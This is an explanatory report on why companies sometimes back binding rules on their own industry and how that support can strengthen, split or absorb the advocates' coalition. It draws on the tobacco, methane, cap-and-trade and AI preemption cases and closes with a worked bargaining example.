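# When a company backs regulation of its own industry: effects on the coalition for stronger rules

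## What changes when a company supports rules on its own industry?

Companies usually oppose new rules on their own products, and they usually do so together through trade associations. Occasionally one breaks with the rest and asks for regulation. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, called for international limits on them in 1986, and environmental advocates have often said that this helped secure a treaty. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, called for federal regulation of tobacco in 2000, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (2005) concluded that the company had planned to divide public health groups.

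Similar breaks have since happened in oil and gas, finance and artificial intelligence. Each time, the people already campaigning for rules have had to decide how to respond to their new supporter, and they have gained strength, split, or settled for less than they had wanted.

### The firm and the two coalitions

A pro-regulation insider firm is a company that publicly supports binding rules on its own industry. This excludes companies that support such rules only in private, back only voluntary standards, or want rules only for other industries.

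"Publicly" excludes support that a company voices only in private. Nikolai Drahos's *Breaking ranks* traces the positions American oil and gas companies took between 2014 and 2021 on federal rules for methane, a greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines. Under President Obama, a few companies favored the rules and said so privately to their trade associations or to officials, but none would say so in public. Their associations were fighting the rules, and a company that stays quiet while its association does this is in practice part of the opposition. "Binding" excludes support for voluntary codes, which companies sometimes offer to avoid legislation. Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, describe how the European PVC industry lobbied in the 1990s for a program of self-regulation to head off European Union limits on heavy-metal additives.

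An insider differs from others who want the same rule in where it earns its money. A supplier of leak detectors gains customers from a methane rule. A start-up with a substitute product gains when the rule raises its established rivals' costs, and a start-up in the same business may be too small for the rule to cover. Investors may fear for the value of their shares. In the methane case, the number of investors writing to companies grew from 37 with $100 billion in 2015 to 140 with more than $5.5 trillion in August 2019, and Drahos reports that some of them set out to "split the industry". All of these supporters can be valuable to a campaign. But the rule does not bind them, and they have no standing among the regulated companies to lose, so their support does not by itself split the industry.

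Kim and Darnall (2016), in *Business as a Collaborative Partner*, describe a type of company similar to the insider firm, which they call "proactive". They sort companies that face a proposed rule by whether they are active in politics and whether they support action on the underlying problem. A proactive company supports action and works with government toward a mandatory rule, while an "anticipatory" company supports action but stays out of politics, adapting and waiting. Kim and Darnall recommend proactive firms to governments as partners because, they argue, a firm hoping to get ahead of its competitors needs a rule strict enough to cause them difficulty. An insider firm may have quite different motives. The definition of the insider firm leaves motive open because the firm's sincerity is usually in dispute.

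An insider firm affects two coalitions. The industry front consists of the companies and trade associations that act together to resist or weaken controls. The advocates' coalition consists of the groups, experts and officials working together for stronger ones. Drahos coined the term "coalition splintering" for the split in the industry front when some firms support regulation. In the methane case, the split was temporary. Under President Obama, the trade associations and more than thirty individual companies publicly opposed the federal rules or argued for looser ones. Under President Trump, whose administration moved to repeal the rules, twelve companies came out for federal regulation, with ExxonMobil, BP and Shell among the first. Executives described chief executives lobbying one another over their positions, and one said the quarrel "almost broke up API", the American Petroleum Institute,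 the industry's largest association. Under President Biden, the institute also came to support a federal rule, and the industry front reunited around that position.

A company that supports regulation can divide its industry without dividing the advocates for stronger rules, or it can divide both. It can also divide neither, if other firms ignore it and the advocates carry on as before. It can divide only the advocates if the whole industry accepts the company's mild proposal but only some advocates do.

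### Four results for the advocates

| Result | What happens to the advocates' coalition | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | It keeps its demand and gains members, access to officials, or votes | Joint letters that repeat the old demand; new sponsors for the same bill; a final text close to what the groups wanted before the firm spoke |
| Fragmented | Members back rival bills, or publicly oppose one another, where they had worked together | Competing letters; withdrawals from a joint campaign; attacks on former partners |
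| Absorbed | It stays united but takes up the firm's weaker demand | Joint letters that drop earlier demands; little public dispute; a final text close to the firm's proposal |
| United against the firm | It keeps its demand and campaigns against the firm's version | A joint statement that names the firm; all the groups on one bill and the firm on another |

A strengthened coalition and an absorbed one can look the same from outside, since both put out friendly joint letters and may celebrate when a bill passes. They differ in whether the groups changed their demands, which nobody can tell without a record of what the groups wanted beforehand. In September 2002, the American cancer, heart and lung groups supported one Senate bill on tobacco while Philip Morris backed two others, which Myers (2002), in *If Philip Morris is Serious About FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, attacked as full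 of loopholes. By 2004, according to the political scientist Michael Givel (2005), major health groups and the company supported identical bills in the House and Senate. Either side could have changed its position to reach that agreement.

A weaker demand does not prove absorption, though. A coalition may trim its demands because the legislature will not pass more, and it might have trimmed them just as far had the company kept silent. Public attacks do not prove that a coalition has split, either, since two groups can quarrel in the press about a company and still support the same bill.

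### Supporting regulation and supporting a bill

A company can support regulation in principle while opposing every bill under consideration. When Philip Morris first announced its support for federal regulation, it gave no specifics, and five health organizations asked it for some (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *Public Health Groups Call on Philip Morris to Support Meaningful FDA Regulation*, 2000). Similarly, Drahos notes that the twelve oil and gas companies supported some form of methane regulation, but that it is unclear how strict a rule they would have accepted. At least some of them opposed full repeal while wanting changes to the existing rules. Vormedal and Meckling raise the possibility that a firm might propose a policy it knows cannot pass in order to stall the process. A statement of principle is therefore weak evidence of what a firm wants. Its position on a particular bill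 is better evidence, and its position on amendments is better still, because legislators settle how strict the rule will be when they amend the bill.

In the United States, much of the argument over a bill's strength concerns preemption, in which a higher-level law cancels or bars lower-level ones. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) explains that Congress can preempt state law expressly, in the statute's words, or by implication, through the statute's structure and purpose. ChangeLab Solutions, a health-law organization, distinguishes between federal floors and ceilings. A floor sets a minimum and lets states go further. For example, the Clean Water Act overrides state pollution standards that are looser than the federal one but allows stricter ones. A ceiling sets a limit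 that state law may not exceed.

A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, can only add to what advocates have. If federal law instead sets a ceiling, advocates give up the stricter state laws they have won, or might soon win, in exchange for one rule that applies everywhere. Whether they gain from this trade depends on how strict that rule is. Companies have a clear interest in the trade. A Philip Morris executive said that the company backed federal legislation because it opposed a "patchwork" of state rules, according to California Healthline's *Philip Morris Wants FDA Tobacco Regulation*. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) find precedents for such bargains. They conclude that Congress is most likely to regulate a technology when supporters of regulation can compromise with an industry that fears multiplying state requirements more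 than any single federal rule.

Advocates' gains from the bargain have varied a good deal. California set the first American limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, and carmakers argued that the state was a special case. Once New York and Pennsylvania began considering limits of their own, the industry called for national standards. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution but let California seek a waiver to set stricter ones. Food manufacturers lobbied in the late 1980s to preempt state nutrition labels, and they got preemption along with tough federal rules that states could enforce but not change. The campaign to label genetically modified food did much worse. Vermont passed a labeling law in 2014, and less than a month after it took effect President Obama signed an act that barred such state laws and set a far weaker federal standard. The campaign lost most of what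 it had won, but Fu and Phillips-Robins add that a broad expert consensus saw no extra risk in these foods, so the public may have lost little.

Preemption is now a central issue in federal AI legislation. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. The sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Rep. Trahan's office said the bill would preempt state rules only on the catastrophic risks that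 the federal framework addresses, leaving states their authority over matters such as child safety and privacy. It also announced that the advocacy group Public Knowledge now backed the bill, though a sponsor's office has an incentive to publicize endorsements. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another advocacy group, was less supportive. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI criticized the lack of a channel for whistleblowers and called the preemption language controversial.

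A coalition has fragmented only if groups that had worked together back rival bills or openly oppose each other. Public Knowledge and ARI took different positions on one bill, which is not enough by itself. Under a looser standard, almost every campaign would count as fragmented, because advocates rarely agree on every clause.

### The counterfactual problem

If a rule passes a year after a firm endorses it, crediting the firm means claiming that the rule would have failed or turned out differently without its support, and nobody can observe what would have happened. The firm's effect is even harder to judge because firms tend to switch to supporting a rule when it already looks likely to pass. By then, opposing the rule gains a company little, while supporting it may get officials to listen to the company's views on the details.

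The methane case shows how badly judging influence by results can mislead. When the American Petroleum Institute endorsed federal regulation in 2021, Democrats controlled both houses of Congress and needed only a simple majority to restore the Obama-era rules, and the legal challenges to the government's authority were over. In its own documents and statements, the institute said it wanted "a seat at the table". The twelve companies that had backed regulation earlier did so while the government was dismantling the rules, and the government dismantled them anyway. Anyone who judged by results would credit the institute, which was largely adjusting to a decision that others already had the votes to make, and would dismiss the companies that had taken the greater risk.

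A company's support for a rule can be genuine or strategic. A genuine supporter expects to be better off with the rule than with no rule. A strategic supporter would rather have no rule, but backs one to gain influence over it or to avoid a stricter one. Vormedal and Meckling call genuine supporters "allies" of regulation and strategic ones "frenemies". Strategic support can still help a campaign, because a nervous legislator can point to it just as easily. But it may lead to a weaker text, and it spreads as firms copy their peers once support looks respectable. Ten corporate endorsements may therefore reflect one or two firms' decisions, with the rest following.

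*Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson 2002), a study of employers and the American welfare state, describes a more general version of this difficulty. Suppose a law could take six forms, A0, A1, A2, B2, B1 and B0. Advocates like A0 best and each later version less, and the firm has the opposite ranking. If the legislature considers only B2 and B1 and chooses B2, the advocates win the vote, but the firm still gets a law it prefers to A0, A1 or A2. A coalition that boasts of beating a company on an amendment may have already lost the more important contest over which versions the legislature would consider.

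Support that comes after a law passes is just as misleading. Employer hostility to the Social Security Act of 1935 faded with time, but Hacker and Pierson warn against treating the later acceptance as proof that business had wanted the law. Employers may have given up hope of repeal, softened the law in practice, or changed their minds. Sometimes the firms that a law hurt most have closed, leaving the survivors to speak for the industry.

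Timing can help show whether a firm's support is sincere. A firm that backs a rule when the rule is unlikely to pass is more likely to mean it. Vormedal and Meckling expect strategic support to turn back into opposition when the political environment changes, so what a firm does after the pressure lifts is also evidence. But even sincere support may not have influenced the outcome. Showing influence takes more specific evidence, such as a legislator who changed a vote and gave the firm's support as the reason, or a clause that no one else had wanted and that entered the text after the firm asked for it.

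## Why would a company ask for rules that bind it?

A rule that raises a company's costs can still increase its profits if competitors' costs rise by more. This is the best-studied commercial reason for supporting regulation, but companies have others. A company's public position also may not match what it wants.

### Gaining market share

Suppose two firms, A and B, each sell 100 units at a profit of 10 per unit, so each earns 1,000. A new rule adds 1 to A's cost per unit and 4 to B's, perhaps because A has newer equipment. If 20 units of B's sales move to A, then A sells 120 units at a profit of 9 and earns 1,080. If only 10 units move, A sells 110 and earns 990, less than it earned without the rule. A must gain just over 11 units to break even, so a lower compliance cost is not enough to make it want the rule.

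Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* models it for climate policy. Two firms, A and B, offer campaign contributions to a policymaker, who cares about both the money and the policy and decides how strict the rule will be. The firms then choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. If the rule adds a cost of *a* to each unit A makes and *b* to each unit B makes, A's profit is (M − 2*a* + *b*)²/9, where M measures the size of the market. A therefore gains only if its added cost is less than half of B's. If it is 60 percent of B's, A loses profit and will oppose the rule alongside B, even though the rule raises A's costs by less.

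The simple example holds the price fixed, but in Kennard's model customers bear part of the cost. If each firm starts by selling 100 units at a profit of 10 per unit, and the rule adds 1 per unit to A's costs and 4 to B's, the price rises by about 1.67. A's total profit rises from 1,000 to about 1,138, and B's falls from 1,000 to about 588. If the rule cost A 3 per unit instead of 1, A's profit would fall to about 871.

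The threshold also depends on how many firms compete and how many of them the rule covers. When the rule covers all ten firms in an industry, a firm gains if its added cost is less than nine-tenths of its rivals' average. If two domestic firms compete with two foreign firms that the rule does not cover, a domestic firm gains only if its added cost is less than a quarter of its domestic rival's.

Xcel Energy, an electricity company, opposed a 2004 ballot measure in Colorado that required utilities to use more renewable power. Voters passed it, and the requirement turned out to burden Xcel's biggest competitors, which ran older natural gas plants, far more than Xcel. Xcel gained market share, and it joined the successful campaign for a stricter requirement in 2007. Aluminum producers split in a similar way over a 2009 cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions through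 tradable permits. Alcoa, which relied heavily on hydropower, supported the bill. Noranda, whose only smelter bought electricity from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal, lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico.

Kennard also tested the argument on American listed companies' lobbying over the 2009 bill. Companies were more likely to lobby for it if their competitors were in coal-dependent areas, where adjusting would cost more. When competitors' expected costs were one standard deviation higher, the probability of supportive lobbying was around 70 percent higher. A company's own location made little difference, which fits the theory that relative costs matter most. But fewer than 1 percent of companies lobbied for the bill, so the increase is small in absolute terms, and Kennard warns that the results are only correlations. Kennard also counts a company as a supporter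 if it reported lobbying and publicly endorsed the bill, which doesn't distinguish companies that wanted the bill from companies that feared something worse.

The strategy is older than climate policy. Vormedal and Meckling give the example of England's Factory Act of 1833, which restricted child labor and working hours. Large urban textile firms supported it after switching to steam power, because their smaller, water-powered competitors depended more on children and long hours. Reformers who wanted to protect children therefore had commercial allies, a pairing economists call "Baptists and bootleggers". A company with a substitute for a restricted product can gain in a similar way, and DuPont was working on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals.

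### Other reasons to want a rule

Like Philip Morris, Dominion Energy wanted one national rule instead of different state ones. Dominion, which owned interstate pipelines, told the federal government in 2019 that differences between states made it hard to comply with methane rules, and that it preferred "a consistent and rigorous national standard". A company that already faces a strict rule at home may also want its competitors elsewhere to face it. After Germany began to require catalytic converters in the 1980s, German carmakers lobbied for emission limits across Europe. But Kennard doubts that multinational companies support climate policy because they want uniform rules. A multinational that buys its materials abroad can gain from rules that differ between countries, because a domestic rule makes its competitors' materials more expensive but not its own.

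Regulation can also protect companies from lawsuits. In the early twentieth century, injured American workers could sue their employers, and employers disliked the expense and unpredictability. Workmen's compensation laws offered set payments instead. When the National Association of Manufacturers sent questionnaires to 25,000 employers in 1910, 95 percent favored automatic compensation, according to a history that Hacker and Pierson quote. This looks like genuine support, since without such a law employers would have kept facing lawsuits.

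Companies also have a reputational reason to ask for binding rules, because the public often judges an industry as a whole. The head of Shell in the United States wrote in 2019 that methane leaks anywhere in the industry hurt Shell's business by damaging the reputation of natural gas. Shell could not make other companies repair their equipment. BP told regulators that voluntary action by several companies was "not enough to solve the problem".

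Investors and potential employees may press a company to protect its reputation. Some people in the oil industry blamed its hiring difficulties on its role in climate change, and the number of petroleum engineering graduates halved between 2016 and 2021, though low oil prices may explain part of the fall. Investors can also push a company toward opposition. In *Fighting the Future*, Finnegan and Meckling (2026) compared American energy-related companies between 2012 and 2020, using campaign contributions to measure their opposition to climate policy. Opposition was stronger among publicly traded companies than among similar private ones, and among companies that paid out more to shareholders. Finnegan and Meckling suggest that impatient owners will not accept climate policy because a company bears the costs now and gets most of the benefits later. The investors who campaigned on methane were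 a vocal minority asking for something fairly cheap.

Executives may also sincerely believe that their industry is doing harm, a motive the main models mostly leave out. Firms in Kennard's model care only about profit. Vormedal and Meckling call support "sincere" when it matches the company's material interests, although they accept that leadership and culture affect how a company understands those interests. An executive who worries about harm has good reason to want a rule, because a company that takes an expensive precaution alone may lose customers to competitors that do not, while a rule makes every company take it. A company that only wants to raise its rivals' costs can make the same argument, so outside observers cannot use the argument to tell which motive a company has.

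### From private preference to public position

Drahos explains a company's position in two steps. The company first works out whether the rule would make it better off, considering both its reputation and what the rule would cost or earn it compared with its competitors. It may therefore want a rule that costs it money, provided the cost is small and the gain in reputation is large.

Two outside pressures then affect what the company decides to say in public. One is stakeholder pressure, which comes from investors, campaigners, politicians and other companies in the industry. The other is policy inevitability, the company's estimate of how likely the rule is to pass or, if it already exists, to survive. When these pressures conflict with the company's own preference, it may hide that preference.

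This model builds on two earlier ones. Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, studied how companies responded to the European Union's plans for a carbon market and sorted their strategies by whether they stood to gain and how much regulatory pressure they felt. Vormedal and Meckling later revised that scheme. The three typologies largely agree:

| The company's situation | Meckling | Vormedal and Meckling | Drahos |
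|---|---|---|---|
| Loses from the rule; little pressure to accept it | Opposition | Opposition | Genuine opposition |
| Loses from the rule; strong pressure to accept it | Hedging | Strategic support | Strategic support |
| Gains from the rule; little pressure for it, or pressure against it | Non-participation | Non-participation | Strategic opposition |
| Gains from the rule; strong pressure for it | Support | Sincere support | Genuine support |

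When a company would gain from a rule but the political mood is against the rule, Vormedal and Meckling expect the company to take no side. In Drahos's model, however, it may remain part of the opposition, as the companies that privately favored methane rules did under President Obama.

Such companies keep quiet partly because of what Drahos calls precipitation risk, the risk that supporting a rule, or even failing to oppose it strongly enough, will lead to a result that hurts the company. A company may be able to live with the proposed rule but fear the next one. Oil and gas companies had this fear about the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on methane from new facilities, which an executive called "the camel's nose under the tent". Their fear had a solid legal basis, because once the EPA regulated new facilities, the Clean Air Act required it to regulate the far more numerous existing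 ones.

Companies also worry about their standing with their peers. They need one another's help on many issues, so a company that departs from the shared position on one may lose influence over the rest. An official at one oil company said that trade associations could shut such a company out of their discussions. An executive whose company supported methane regulation compared the company to "the cousin at the table" whom nobody would have missed. Peer pressure can also push a company to accept regulation. Once an industry is bargaining over a rule's details, a company that still opposes any rule gets in the way.

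### Why oil and gas companies split over methane

Drahos based this account on 71 confidential interviews, held between 2022 and 2024, and on thousands of pages of internal documents that a congressional inquiry released. The interviewees included 13 company representatives, 15 trade association representatives, and investors, campaigners and officials. The government completed the federal rule at issue in 2016, later rescinded it and then restored it. Companies were arguing about the same rule throughout, so changes in the rule itself cannot explain why they changed their positions.

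Twelve companies broke ranks under President Trump. Five of them, ExxonMobil, BP, Shell, Total and ConocoPhillips, were among the seven "majors", the largest international oil companies. Another five were producers (Equinor, Pioneer, Jonah, Cimarex and BHP), and two, Equitrans and Dominion, transported gas. EQT, Occidental, Devon and Cheniere followed in 2021, along with three trade associations. Chevron is not on Drahos's list.

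Under President Obama, the industry expected the methane rule to be expensive and still hoped to defeat it in court. Investors had barely begun to ask about methane, and many people saw gas as a helpful step away from coal. Finding and fixing leaks then became cheaper, and an executive at one large company described the cost as "real but not material". Some large companies were already cutting their leaks, so repeal would do little for them. An influential 2018 paper estimated that the industry's methane emissions were about 60 percent above the EPA's figure, and better satellites were about to make leaks harder to hide. Investors were "going after the whales", as an executive put it, so smaller companies faced much less scrutiny, and their costs were still significant.

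A belief that regulation was inevitable cannot explain why the twelve companies spoke up while the government was dismantling the rule. An internal Shell email from 2019 also shows that the company's public support for the rule had caused it trouble with the Trump administration. This is good evidence that at least some of the companies really preferred a federal rule, though one executive told Drahos that certain other companies' private positions did not match their public ones.

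It is less clear why they preferred it. Some executives accused the majors of "culling the herd", or using regulation to drive smaller competitors out of business. Interviewees from companies that had supported the rule denied this, and Drahos gives more weight to their concern for the future of natural gas. But these interviewees had an obvious reason to deny it, and either motive would lead large companies with low costs to be the first in the industry to support regulation.

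### Support under threat

A company's support for a rule is much weaker evidence of what it wants when a stricter rule may pass without that support. Hacker and Pierson illustrate this with the Social Security Act of 1935. In October 1934 Robert Lund, chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers, privately told a group of prominent employers that nearly all the business leaders advising the government wanted to oppose unemployment insurance but were inclined "to support something which they themselves don't believe in". Marion Folsom, an Eastman Kodak executive who served on an advisory council for the bill, estimated that only about 5 percent of employers wanted anything like Social Security.

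Hacker and Pierson call this kind of support "strategic accommodation". It gained employers little in 1935. The employers on the advisory council wanted workers to contribute to unemployment insurance, but did not get this. Insurance lobbyists, with the reported backing of more than 100 employers, persuaded the Senate to exempt firms that had their own pension plans, but House and Senate negotiators removed the exemption. Other scholars, notably Peter Swenson, argue that employers often supported welfare programs because they stood to benefit from them.

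Vormedal and Meckling argue that strategic and genuine support both occur but have different causes. Threats of regulation, activist campaigns and the example of other companies produce strategic support. Genuine support comes from changes in how a company makes money, such as cheaper technology or a policy that has already rewarded early investment. They distinguish the two kinds by checking whether a position fits the company's material interests and whether the company takes the same position everywhere.

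The cap-and-trade bill of 2009 shows how the tests work. The electric utilities American Electric Power and Duke Energy got 84 percent and nearly 70 percent of their power from coal, so a limit on carbon was against their interests. They supported a version that would give them plenty of free permits and opposed any proposal to auction them. Duke's chief executive had said in 2005 that when a parade forms in Washington, you can "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours". Exelon, by contrast, got over 90 percent of its power from nuclear plants and expected the bill to bring gains equal to 36 percent of its operating income. Exelon and Pacific Gas & Electric, another low-carbon utility, left the US Chamber of Commerce in protest at its opposition to regulating greenhouse gases.

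Later events broadly support this classification. American Electric Power opposed President Obama's next major attempt to limit power plant emissions. Vormedal and Meckling also judge General Motors' 2011 support for strict fuel economy standards to have been strategic. The company sided with President Trump when he moved to relax those standards, then changed sides again soon after he lost the 2020 election. Vormedal argued in *From Foe to Friend?* (2011) that a critical mass of leading industries pushing for regulation can create new political momentum, so such reversals matter to advocates counting supporters.

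The test of material interest can mistake sincere support for strategic support, however. If a coal-burning utility supported a carbon limit because its executives were worried about the climate, the test would classify its support as strategic. The test can identify companies that stand to gain from a rule, but it cannot show that a company with nothing to gain is insincere.

### How to tell the motives apart

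If a rule would require only what a company already does, supporting it adds little expense and is consistent with almost any motive. Support for a rule that would cost the company more than its present practice is stronger evidence that it is concerned about harm, especially if the rule would cost it more than it would cost competitors. In the two-firm example, if the rule cost A 4 a unit and B 1, A could not be supporting it to gain market share. A might still be protecting its reputation or trying to avoid a stricter rule.

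Support given before a rule looked likely to pass is probably genuine, but the motive may still be commercial, since a company that hopes to gain market share also has reason to start early. Early support also carries little risk if the company expects the rule to fail. It is better evidence of sincerity when it angers the government of the day or loses the company influence in its trade association.

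The company's reaction to amendments can reveal more about its motives. If it mainly wants uniform rules, it should lose interest in a federal bill amended to leave state laws in place. If it wants protection from lawsuits, its support should depend on the clause that provides it. A company seeking market share should dislike help for competitors with high costs. Kennard's model shows that such help can make the final rule less strict, because the company has less incentive to lobby for it. A company worried about harm should accept other effective ways to reduce that harm, including ones that give the company no advantage.

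A company that endorses a bill while paying dues to an association working to defeat it may be hedging, or it may be trying to change the association from within. Private documents can settle such questions, but they tend to become public late. Congress released Shell's 2019 email in 2024, three years after the government restored the methane rule.

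## How can one company's support strengthen or split the campaign for stronger rules?

Advocates usually have to respond to a company long before anyone can establish its motives. Whatever those motives are, the company can make a strong bill more likely to pass, which helps the whole coalition. But it can also put a weaker bill before the legislature, and groups that agreed when there was only one bill may then disagree about which to support.

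### Baptists and bootleggers

The best-known theory of alliances between campaigners and companies comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who began reviewing proposed regulations at a federal council in 1976. Yandle expected industries to want help getting rid of costly rules, but some of their representatives were afraid the council would succeed. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close.

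Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that lasting social regulation needs both bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists give politicians a public reason to act, and bootleggers spend part of their expected profits on getting the law passed. Bootleggers also save on enforcement, because Baptists watch for violations. The two groups don't need to negotiate or even meet.

If this is right, an insider firm is most useful to a campaign that has public sympathy but little money. The theory also predicts conflict between the allies over the details of the rules. Bootleggers wanted to stop legal sales on Sundays, but a ban on Sunday drinking would have hurt them. Yandle's main environmental example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulfur from smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulfur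 coal. Power companies then had much less reason to buy cleaner coal from western mines. Most environmental groups and eastern high-sulfur coal interests celebrated the law, although Yandle suggests that in some cases it was no victory for clean air.

Yandle supports the theory with cases that fit it, but these do not test it. In one case, rules to protect the northern spotted owl restricted logging on 320,000 acres owned by the timber company Weyerhaeuser, but also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Lumber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter earnings in 1992 rose 81 percent to $86.6 million. The company clearly gained, but that does not show that it helped bring about the restrictions.

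### What else a company can add

Industries often argue that a proposed rule is technically impossible or ruinously expensive. Legislators find this hard to judge, because most of the people who know what compliance would cost work for the industry. A company that says it can comply has the same inside knowledge as the companies that say they cannot, and its example refutes the claim that nobody can comply. Its statements are most reliable about its own costs, since a company hoping to raise its rivals' costs has a reason to exaggerate how easily those rivals could comply.

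The company also ends the appearance that business is united. In June 1998 Shell announced that it was leaving the Global Climate Coalition, a business group that opposed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gas emissions. Yandle recounts that Friends of the Earth, which had campaigned against Shell, immediately said it would press Exxon to do the same. How much one departure matters probably depends on who runs the industry's joint efforts. In *Business Collective Action*, Buchanan, Christiansen and colleagues (2025) distinguish efforts that reflect the interests of all participating companies from those that a few companies control. A trade association controlled by a few companies can carry on after losing a small member, but one of the controlling companies may be able to change the association's position.

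A company's support may also help legislators who fear being accused of hurting business, because they can answer that a company in the industry backs the bill. *IG Influence on Policy Proposals and Passage* reports that Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019) found that bills gained more cosponsors, and were more likely to pass, when letters circulating in Congress listed endorsements from interest groups. But those endorsements came from interest groups in general, not from companies that the bill would regulate.

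Finally, a company can help advocates write a rule that works. In *Teaming Up Across Political Divides*, Choi studied organizations' comments to the EPA on greenhouse gas standards. Environmental groups that partnered with polluting companies gave more specific evidence in their comments than businesses or other environmental groups did. Their comments were also closer to the final rules, and EPA officials cited them more often.

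The corporate partnerships seem to have moved environmental groups' comments closer to those of business. Choi used software that maps words and documents by how words are used, and measured whether each comment lay nearer to words about research and technology or to words about cutting emissions. Companies tend to emphasize technology when they want to avoid cuts. Comments from groups with corporate partners leaned more toward technology than those from other environmental groups, though less than those from business. But Choi's main analysis identified partnerships from the companies that environmental groups listed on their websites, and a listing does not show that the company helped write a particular comment. Groups that accept corporate partners may also have been more technical and friendlier to business before the partnerships began.

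A company can also use an alliance to keep information from officials. *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk, 2024) models two groups that can investigate whether a policy would work and then lobby either separately or together. If they lobby separately, they compete for the policymaker's approval, so each reveals the favorable evidence it finds for its own proposal. If they form a coalition, they agree on one proposal and can hide an unfavorable result. The policymaker cannot tell whether they hid a second study or never did one.

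In one of Dodyk's illustrations, a policymaker initially gives a proposal a 25 percent chance of being good. One favorable study raises this to 60 percent, while one favorable and one unfavorable study together would imply about 33 percent. If the coalition shows only the favorable study, a policymaker who allows for the possibility of a hidden one would still put the chance at about 51 percent. A policymaker who approves anything above 50 percent would therefore approve a proposal that the full evidence did not justify. In the model, coalitions withhold unfavorable evidence when the policymaker's alternative is weak and the groups' aims differ moderately. When the alternative is strong, the groups pool their favorable evidence because they need all of it to win.

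### How the same support can divide advocates

When there is only one serious bill, advocates who want a modest law and those who want a strict one can both support it without settling their differences. If a company offers a weaker bill that is more likely to pass, they have to choose between the two. They already disagreed, but the disagreement had no practical consequences until then.

Negotiations can widen the gap between campaign groups. A company that wants a deal usually talks to the groups closest to its own position, and those groups learn what it might concede and get to comment on drafts. The other groups hear about the deal late and have no reason to defend it. This can happen without any plan to divide the groups. For example, it may happen when companies and environmental groups negotiate a joint proposal, as they did on climate change in the US Climate Action Partnership.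 It can also be deliberate, as in Project Sunrise, Philip Morris's internal plan to weaken tobacco control.

The company's support can also change how politicians see groups that hold out for a stricter law. Once the company and several respected organizations back a bill, its sponsors can present it as a sensible compromise. A group may then look extreme even though it has been asking for the same law for years.

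Preemption can divide advocates by where they work. Yandle argues that environmentalists like federal laws because lobbying Congress is easier than lobbying fifty state capitols, so a national organization may be fairly comfortable with the company's demand for a single federal law. A group that has just won a strict law in its own state has much more to lose if the company makes preemption a condition of its support.

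### A bargaining example

This invented example, with arbitrary numbers, shows how these effects interact. Suppose a law's strictness runs from 0 (no law) to 10. Moderate groups want a 6 and strict groups want a 10. A group's gain from a law is how much closer the law comes to what the group wants, compared with no law.

Advocates have a strong bill with a strictness of 7. With no law, moderates are 6 points from their ideal, and the strong bill would leave them 1 point away, a gain of 5. Strict groups would go from 10 points away to 3, a gain of 7. The company proposes a bill with a strictness of 3, which would bring each group 3 points closer. The strong bill has a 0.3 chance of passing and the company's bill has a 0.6 chance. Multiplying each gain by the chance of getting it gives the expected gain:

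| What the groups support | Moderates (want 6) | Strict groups (want 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong bill, 0.3 chance | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 | 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 |
| Company's bill, 0.6 chance | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 |
| Strong bill with the company's support, 0.5 chance | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Company's bill, 0.6 chance, if Congress may strengthen it later | 3.6 × 0.6 = 2.16 | 4.2 × 0.6 = 2.52 |

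Moderates prefer the company's bill and strict groups prefer the strong one, so the coalition splits even though nobody has behaved badly or misunderstood anything. If the company instead supports the strong bill and raises its chance of passing to 0.5, both groups prefer the strong bill and the coalition stays together.

The company would not need to help that much. If its own bill still has a 0.6 chance of passing, moderates return to the strong bill once that bill's chance exceeds 0.36. Strict groups give up on the strong bill only if its chance falls below about 0.26, and then the whole coalition prefers the company's bill. The coalition splits only when the strong bill's chance is between those two figures.

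In the last row of the table, Congress has a 0.3 chance of later raising the weak law from 3 to 7. The weak law is then worth 3 plus 0.3 × 2, or 3.6, to moderates and 3 plus 0.3 × 4, or 4.2, to strict groups. Both now prefer the company's bill to the strong one. Strict groups would accept the company's bill at any chance of strengthening above one in eight. But if the law is hard to amend, and preemption stops states from passing stricter laws that would put pressure on Congress, that chance may be close to zero, and the coalition splits again.

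Preemption can unite the coalition when states already have laws. Suppose those laws are together equivalent to a national strictness of 2, and either federal bill would replace them. The company's bill would improve on them by only 1 point, so its expected gain is 0.6 for both groups. The strong bill's expected gain is 0.9 for moderates and 1.5 for strict groups, so the coalition unites against the company. With these numbers, moderates stop supporting the company's bill once the state laws are equivalent to a national strictness above 1.

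The example assumes that groups care only about expected strictness, agree on the probabilities and cannot change them. Real groups often disagree about the probabilities, which can split a coalition even if its members want the same thing. A moderate group that gives the strong bill a 0.4 chance should support it, while one that gives it a 0.2 chance should support the company's bill.

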